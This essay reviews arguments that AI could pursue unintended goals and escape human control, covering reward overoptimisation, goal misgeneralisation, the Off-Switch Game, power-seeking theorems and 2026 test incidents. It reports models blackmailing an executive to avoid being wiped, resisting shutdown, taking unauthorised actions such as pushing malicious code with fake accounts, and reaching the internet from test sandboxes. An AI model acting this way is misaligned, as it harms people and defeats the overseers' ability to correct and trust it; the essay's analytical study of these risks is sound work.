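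The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and it drops to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", citing the risk of helping competitors. Even so, the claim that AI speeds up AI research now has supporting measurements, which it lacked in 2024.

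Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, considers a doubling in the speed of overall progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on both computation and algorithms, so if computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. She estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they used to.

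The Science paper's rates give a somewhat higher figure. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, so the annual growth factor would rise from 10.5 to about 110 (10.5 × 10.5). Computation would still contribute a factor of 4.2, so algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 26 instead of 2.5. At the old pace, that much algorithmic progress would have taken about 3.6 years.

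Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the computation for their experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms. In her simple economic model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Because the easiest improvements are found first, she raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

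Her estimate depends on its inputs. A 1.4-fold acceleration in algorithms would need only twice the labour, while a threefold acceleration would need nine times as much. By extrapolating the compounding, she arrives at AI far beyond human ability within a year, though she calls this calculation naive. Her point about easy improvements also makes that outcome less likely, because if each discovery is harder than the last, AI has to keep getting better just to maintain the faster pace. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), adds that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks and that computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles are removed.

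As of July 2025, experts had not settled how far the automation of AI research could go. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, records both agreement and disagreement on the question at a workshop that month. The Science paper takes no position on it, and its premise of rapid progress does not require AI to improve itself in a runaway loop.

### Whether progress stops at human level

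Finally, Bengio and colleagues see "no fundamental reason" for AI progress to slow down or stop when it reaches human ability. They note that narrow systems had already surpassed people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. They add that AI systems can act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and exchange information more quickly, and that a developer can run millions of copies.

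The argument refutes the idea that human ability is a natural ceiling. It is weaker as a prediction, because the paper's examples come from fields where a system can learn from a reliable signal even after it passes every human expert. The rules of a game determine who won, and scientists can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one. Much human work lacks such a signal. For a business strategy or a piece of historical writing, developers rely more on human judgement, and people may not recognise an answer that is better than their own. The word "fundamental" also leaves room for practical obstacles such as a shortage of chips.

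Results from late 2026 broadly follow this division. On 6 October OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, but researchers at least have a way to find such errors in mathematics. Models have also advanced quickly in games and in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

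Ordinary professional work has proved harder for AI models. Epoch AI tested whether six models could automate the organisation by giving them eleven realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the answer was "not yet".

AI in December 2026 therefore outperforms most people in several demanding fields, which may already satisfy a lenient reading of "many critical domains". It does not yet match people in most cognitive work, so it is not a generalist system as the authors define one. The authors were right to treat such systems as a serious possibility, because AI's abilities have improved much faster since 2024 than in the year before they published. It is unclear whether generalist systems will arrive before 2040, when the authors' period ends, but some developers are working to a much shorter schedule.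 OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

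## How an AI system could end up with goals nobody intended

The argument that people could lose control of AI depends both on some systems pursuing goals people do not want and on people being unable to stop them. Rapid progress alone is not a reason to expect goals people do not want, because a very capable system could do what its developers wanted and be very useful. In one short paragraph, Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a system could end up with unwanted goals. A malicious developer could build in a harmful goal on purpose, and a well-meaning developer could cause one by accident, through reward misspecification or goal misgeneralisation.

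The authors present this as a risk, not a prediction. They write that people "risk creating" such systems, and that well-meaning developers "may inadvertently" do so, if they build highly advanced autonomous AI before research produces breakthroughs. They also don't claim that AI would be hostile or conscious. A system with an unintended goal could do harm without ill will, just as a chess program takes its opponent's queen without ill will.

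Two of the supporting claims are much more certain than the conclusion. The reward "usually fails to fully capture" what developers intend, and the training data "never" cover every relevant situation. Both claims are close to truisms. But an imperfect reward can still produce an acceptable system, just as medical schools with imperfect exams still train competent doctors. The argument therefore depends on how large the errors are and whether they grow or shrink as AI becomes more capable.

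### Goals that someone builds in

The authors discuss malicious design in one sentence, without a citation. This possibility is the easiest to accept because it requires no accident, since anyone who can train a model can choose what to reward. In the *Sleeper agents* experiment, deliberately trained deception survived standard safety training, which suggests that later developers may also fail to remove a goal someone has built in.

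Making a model behave worse may not even require training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved more often when given a two-sentence instruction to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals.

Better training methods would not solve the problem of malicious design and could make it worse, because a method that reliably instils good values could probably instil bad ones too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical further training. The models could end up with different values, so whoever writes the documents has much control over those values. Protection therefore has to come largely from controlling who can train and alter powerful models.

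### When the reward is wrong

The Science paper supports its claim about rewards by citing an article by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who is also one of the paper's co-authors. The article compares the problem to an incomplete contract. An employer cannot write down everything a worker should and should not do, so the employer relies on law, custom and common sense to fill the gaps. A reward has similar gaps, but nothing guarantees that an AI system will fill them sensibly.

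In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how much damage these gaps do in language models. Developers often refine such models by asking people to compare pairs of answers. They use the comparisons to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model makes mistakes, so an answer can score well without being good.

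Using human judges to trace this effect would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead and defined its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons, optimised answers against these smaller models, and then scored the answers with the gold model.

One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling: the language model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. As n increases, the chosen answers become less typical of the starting model. Researchers measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. Gao and colleagues call its square root d, and found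 that

true reward = d(α − βd)

This multiplies out to αd − βd². The coefficient α sets how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that improvement. The loss, βd², grows with the square of d, so it eventually overtakes the gain, αd. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, the average for the starting model, at d = α/β. The table illustrates this with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.1.

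| d | Gain (αd) | Loss (βd²) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 14.4 | −2.4 |

In this example, true reward rises with optimisation until d = 5, where it peaks at 2.5. Beyond d = 10, the answers are worse than with no optimisation. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

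The invented values extend the curve far beyond what anyone measured. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2, and reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning, which changes the model instead of choosing among its answers, followed a related formula, d(α − β log d). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so the problem is not limited to one technique.

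Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better in all its training examples, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then pushes the language model towards answers that are far too long. The researchers had seen this in other experiments. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which is encouraging. In the illustration, halving β would double both the peak reward and the value of d at which it occurs. More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes the same gap.

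The Science paper cites a study by Gao and colleagues for the claim that more capable AI systems can better exploit weaknesses in oversight and testing, but the study is a poor fit for that claim. It compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did. Two sizes are too few to settle the question, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can. The claim does not depend on this study, because the Science paper also cites two others for it. The study better supports the claim that optimising harder against a flawed measure can make the results worse.

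The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgment, because the gold model is by definition always right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A reward model that predicted human approval perfectly would still have rewarded this behavior.

Overlong answers and a fake grasp are far from a dangerous goal, but incidents in 2026 came closer. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and in a separate test by AISI one took several unauthorised actions on the live internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The second fault closely resembles the Science paper's description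 of systems that pursue "the literal specification rather than the intended outcome". However, the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was still investigating, so the incidents do not prove that a faulty reward was the cause.

### When the reward is right

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. One of the colleagues, Krueger, later co-wrote the Science paper.

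In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin, its intended goal, and went to the end of the level. Unlike in reward misspecification, where a system scores well on the reward without doing what its developers wanted, the CoinRun agent scored badly on a reward that was correctly specified.

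Agents in other games also learned substitute goals. One that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it usually chose the gem. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests with keys, but keys were scarce during training, so collecting them was a good strategy. The agent came to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, so when Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, it still went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless.

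Crediting such a simple program with a goal can sound odd, so Langosco and colleagues offer a definition. They compare how probable the agent's path through the game, τ, would be for an agent pursuing some goal, p_agt(τ), and for a program with no goal, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). Under this test, an agent in a small grid world that went to the goal's old location had a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for an agent that had merely memorised a route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, so it isn't a practical way to check a large language model.

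A "goal" in this sense also doesn't have to be one thing inside the network. Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the part that chooses moves kept the agent going through it in all 114 trials, so the two parts had learned different wrong goals.

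The problem was easy to fix in these games. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent did much better. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), another agent reportedly learned to seek the coin by continuing to train in the new levels, without any reward there. But the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. The developers of a general-purpose system would have to guess which of the many regularities in its training data the system had learned to pursue instead of the intended goal.

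### From a coin to a capable system

The main reason to take these small experiments seriously is that the same reasoning applies to larger systems. After any finite amount of training, more than one goal fits the rewards equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to favour substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to learn or that bring more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love.

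The experiments provide little evidence about how often a capable system would learn a harmful goal. The CoinRun agent learned from images and a single reward, so it had no way to learn that the coin was the goal. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers can describe what they want in words. No one could give early humans such instructions, which also weakens the comparison with evolution.

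Today's models are evidence for this objection. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who led the *Sleeper agents* work, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. A commenter on the post went further, arguing that models start out benign because of what they learn from human text, and that reinforcement learning does too little to change that. The commenter added that today's systems had already shown that "intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimization".

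One reply is that knowing what people want is different from acting on it. In one of the fictional dilemmas Anthropic uses to test its models, an AI learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues print the reasoning of a model that chose to threaten the executive. The reasoning included the point that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but the model still made the threat because its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests.

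The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, gives a more general reply. The good behaviour seen in AIs today comes from situations in which they could not escape human control even if they tried. Developers need to know how an AI would behave when it could escape, but they cannot safely test that directly. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". The CoinRun cure worked because training included levels in which going right was not the same as reaching the coin. The equivalent for a powerful system would be a real chance to take control, which no responsible developer would offer. Carlsmith does not think the problem is hopeless, because researchers can study similar changes of situation where mistakes are harmless.

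A third reply, from the 2026 forum post *Returning to ARC*, is that training may fail to correct the most worrying goals if they appear. A system that behaves well only to earn reward, or to pursue some long-term aim later, can give the same answers in training as one that shares its developers' goals, so both receive the same reward. The post calls the available ways of controlling how models generalise "very crude".

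These replies show that good behaviour so far is incomplete evidence, but not that bad goals are likely. The optimistic case is strongest for models that learn mainly from human text. It weakens as companies rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards results, which Kutasov and colleagues report is growing quickly. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well the values researchers train into a model carry over to new situations, which they can measure.

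### Whether trained values carry over

Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that finished its initial training before Anthropic published the fictional dilemmas, so that training could not have included them. Across three kinds of dilemma (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the model misbehaved 22 percent of the time. The researchers then gave copies of it different additional training, measuring the amount in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

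| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas much like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% or less |

The second row is surprising because the model saw about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the test, yet it still misbehaved two-thirds as often as before. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. The most efficient training had a person face the dilemma while the AI only gave advice, although this looked least like the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match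 Anthropic's written principles for it.

Training on near-copies of the test can also hide a problem that the test would otherwise have revealed. After Anthropic trained a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way, its rate of blackmail in the test fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained this way.

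Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Their explanation for the original misbehaviour supports the Science paper's warning about gaps in training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. When the model had to act on its own, it apparently treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. The model seems to have fallen back on patterns from the text it was trained on earlier, rather than learning the wrong goal from its rewards as the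 CoinRun agent did. Bengio and colleagues do not mention this source of bad goals.

The results give some reason to hope that training can instil lasting values, but Anthropic tested its own models on a limited set of invented situations. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests would miss, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

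In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that AI agents working as researchers devised training that reduced each of ten faults, including deception. The improvement carried over to a separate benchmark, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure these faults, but the Science paper's concern extends to goals that nobody has thought to test for.

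The experiment by Li and colleagues is the closest counterpart to CoinRun in a language model. Models given identical fine-tuning could learn different values, so the examples alone did not determine what they learned. The experiment also offers developers a possible remedy, since documents that explain the intended values can help clarify what the examples leave ambiguous.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic at the end of 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the most obvious kind of training generalised poorly, but it suggests that their better methods have not solved the problem.

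Failures may also be getting harder to notice. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A later model might therefore not explain its motive in plain words the way the model that threatened the executive did.

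## How people could lose the ability to intervene

A system with an unintended goal does limited damage if people notice the problem and can switch it off. Bengio and colleagues argue that people might lose the ability to intervene. A capable system could work to gain influence and avoid interference, or people could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they no longer control the outcome.

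The argument about a system that works against its overseers has several steps. First, the system has a goal that people do not want. Influence and continued operation would help it reach that goal, as they would help with most goals, so it wins people's trust, acquires money and allies, and gets into important computer systems. People try to stop it and fail, and the harm eventually becomes irreversible. This outcome requires every step, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely step.

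The authors' own version of the paper, which has the full references, supports some of these links with citations and only states others.

| Link | What the authors cite |
|---|---|
| Harmful strategies help a system reach its goal | Two mathematical models and two experimental studies |
| The system avoids human intervention | One of those models, the Off-Switch Game |
| It copies itself across computer networks | A 2023 evaluation of AI agents |
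| It gains trust, money and allies | Nothing |
| It gets into critical computer systems | Only a source for how much code AI already helps to write |
| People can no longer intervene | Nothing |
| The loss is irreversible and could end in extinction | Nothing |

The paper also cites two surveys to support its claim that AI is getting better at hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning. Overall, its references explain why a system might try to escape control much better than they explain why it would succeed. This is partly unavoidable, since there has been no such escape to cite.

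The closest thing to a precedent in the paper is the computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine and can be hard to detect. A worm is small and runs on ordinary computers, while the most capable AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, which are harder to use unnoticed. Still, people might have to find every copy of an AI model. If they had a 99 percent chance of finding each of 100 copies, and each search were independent, they would find all 100 only about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100).

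### Why a machine might resist being switched off

A machine with no survival instinct could still resist being switched off, because being off would prevent it from completing its task. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea. Dragan, Abbeel and Russell later co-wrote the Science paper.

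In the game, a robot is considering an action that affects a human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

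- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a human who knows what the action is worth will allow it if it is good and block it if it is bad.

Waiting beats the next best choice by 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this margin Δ and treat it as the robot's incentive to let the human switch it off. If U is the value of the action and the human always chooses correctly, then

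Δ = the smaller of E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

The first quantity is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, here 10 × 0.6 = 6. The second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once, here 10 × 0.4 = 4. The smaller is 4, as before.

As the robot becomes surer that the action is good, P(U < 0) shrinks and so does Δ. At complete certainty, Δ is zero. The robot expects 10 whether it waits or not, so it has no reason to leave the decision to the human. Even a small chance of human error then makes waiting the worse choice. The last column of the table shows the results when the human makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time.

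| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, human never errs | Waiting, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, waiting is better only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and find the same tradeoff between the human's errors and the robot's uncertainty. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. The danger is that a machine that is certain but mistaken would also not defer, because its calculation gives the same result.

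This provides some of the support the Science paper needs. A conventional AI agent takes its reward as given, so it learns nothing about whether its goal is right when a human reaches for the off switch. It treats being switched off as an accident unrelated to the merit of its action. If the switch stopped the robot in the example half the time regardless of merit, waiting would cut the expected value from 2 to 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

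But the model also suggests a remedy, building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. However, a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants keeps asking permission and gets less done, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need for a fine balance. The remedy works only if the machine already aims at the human's good. A system that had learned some other goal would gain nothing from a well-informed human's veto, however uncertain it was about human wishes.

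The game is also very simple, with one human, one decision, and no source of information for the robot except the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. Today's language models also don't choose their words by calculating expected values in this way. The game shows when a rational machine would have a reason to resist being switched off, but it doesn't show that a real one will.

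### Whether most goals favour power

The Off-Switch Game deals with a machine that is trying to help. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what would happen across a huge range of possible goals. They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is the plan that collects the most reward. Their measure of an agent's power in a state s is

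power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent starting in s can collect, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot change it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. E is the average over many reward functions, so power in this sense is the ability to do well whatever the goal turns out to be.

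Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there can choose the better of the two. Its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Turner and colleagues then prove that for most reward functions, avoiding shutdown is the best long-run plan. Here, "most" means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, shutdown is the only best choice in at most half of the arrangements. This is because whenever an arrangement makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping its reward with that of another place where the agent could settle makes the other place better.

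The tendency is stronger when the agent has more alternatives to shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' small example, the agent can settle in three other places, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the minimum share of arrangements that favour avoiding shutdown from half to three-quarters. In a game such as Pac-Man, which has thousands of possible end points, the same follow-up suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

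The theorem is sound, but its assumptions are far from how real AI systems work. It covers perfect plans in a finite world that the agent can fully observe, while real systems learn imperfect plans and see only part of their surroundings. It also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, although, as Turner and colleagues note, designers usually try to specify a good reward.

Bengio and colleagues cite the theorem by Turner and colleagues for the claim that AI systems could use "undesirable strategies" to reach their goals. This claim goes further than the proof, most importantly because the proof does not show that agents that avoid shutdown would also take power from people. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to keep their options open. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they admit that they do not formally understand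 when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on this gap in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he separates three claims that the usual argument runs together. The claims are that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the other two. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

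He also objects to counting arrangements. Suppose developers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland were large enough, the theorem would imply that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make AI safe simply by offering it Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would see that all those states amount to the same thing, then the number of states is also a poor guide to how the agent would treat shutdown.

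The objection weakens the theorem more than it weakens Russell's remark about coffee. An agent whose goal concerns the outside world, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to avoid both counting sheep and being switched off, because neither achieves that goal. The strength of that reason depends on what else the agent values, which neither Russell's remark nor the theorem establishes. Those values depend on training, and the evidence on how well training instils values is mixed.

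### Control that people give away

Bengio and colleagues also describe how people could lose control without any scheming by AI, by handing it influence themselves. The authors' own version of the paper keeps the preprint's argument that competition might force companies, governments and armies to do this.

Once AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply than people, human review becomes the slowest and most expensive part of the process. This puts organisations under pressure to drop it, because one that does can undercut its rivals or, in a war, react before them.

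An example with invented profits shows how this could trap organisations that would all prefer to keep checking their AI's decisions. If two firms both check, each earns 3. If only one stops, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both stop, each earns 2. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns 1 more by stopping, so both stop and each earns 2 instead of 3.

People could make each of these decisions without appearing to give up control. A firm could reverse its decision, at least at first. Later, it may have lost the staff who knew how to do the work, and it would lose business to its competitors if it were the only one to return to human review. An army would face the same problem with more at stake.

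The example assumes that dropping the checks costs a firm little. If unchecked mistakes cost a firm 2, through lawsuits or lost customers, it would earn 2 by dropping the checks while its rival kept them, and 3 by keeping them too. If its rival had dropped them, it would earn nothing by doing the same, and 1 by keeping them. Both firms would then keep their human reviewers. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the organisation that makes a mistake suffers the consequences, and in war it often does not.

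Handing decisions to AI systems skips the steps in which AI gains trust and access, but it leads to catastrophe only if something goes wrong afterwards. If the systems do what people want, it is ordinary delegation. However, the systems might have unintended goals, or each might work as its owner intends while their combined actions produce a result that nobody wanted, such as a war that escalates too fast for anyone to stop.

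For this route, the paper cites two works from 2023 on the harms that AI could do to society. Both were written partly by people who later co-authored the Science paper. The paper gives no measurements of how often organisations have cut back their checks, but there are signs of a move towards less human oversight. AISI (2026) notes in its analysis of a security incident that people increasingly use models "to carry out long tasks without human supervision", and OpenAI's researchers already delegate many tasks to coding agents. However, a company can usually test a change to its code and undo it, which it couldn't do with a missile launch. Of the two routes, the handover needs fewer assumptions about how AI will behave. It may also be easier to prevent, because a rule requiring every competitor to keep human checks would remove the advantage of dropping them.

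### What AI systems have done in tests

Since 2024, researchers have gathered much more evidence about individual steps in this process. Anthropic's 2025 tests came closest to the Off-Switch Game. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model might learn that a company planned to replace it. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96 percent of the scenarios tested, and that models from other companies behaved similarly.

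Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating AIs in fiction. That would fit the Science paper's suggestion that AI could learn harmful strategies from people. It would fit the theorem less well, because a model that imitates a story has not worked out that survival serves its goal. Anthropic has since described other tests in which models acted against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. These scenarios were all staged, so they show what a model might attempt but give little evidence of whether it would succeed.

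The most serious real case occurred in July 2026, when AISI gave several models a standard security exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times, with the models able to access the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

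Almost all of this came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in 9 of the model's 43 runs (21 percent), which leaves one of the 79 runs by all other models. AISI counted 19 separate actions, and Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the other model involved.

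In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, though nobody had told it to. It used deception and social pressure as a means to an end, much as Bengio and colleagues had described. AISI had assigned it a harmless goal, so the incident also shows that a system can use harmful methods without having a sinister goal.

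Human intervention worked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI found no real-world harm. It also accepted some of the blame, saying in a statement quoted by The Record that "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the incident "to some degree".

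AISI's researchers recreated the situation in a closed environment to investigate whether the model had thought the whole exercise was a simulation, which would be an obvious defence of its behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They also found that telling it the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

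These results weaken Thorstad's argument that language models understand human values too well to pursue a goal in monstrous ways. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. But Mythos 5 could also give the right answer when asked, and it attacked anyway. A model's stated judgement is therefore poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

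Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated exercise, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" had warned that such awareness might make good behaviour under evaluation hard to interpret.

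In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in its own tests in which Claude, told that it was in a simulation without internet access, reached the real internet because of a configuration error. The company used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe. It also built a filter that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Anthropic's monitors found that models had used other configuration faults in recent internal tests, but this did not compromise any outside systems.

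The strongest evidence on skill is from December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network that the institute had hardened without planting any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until that April.

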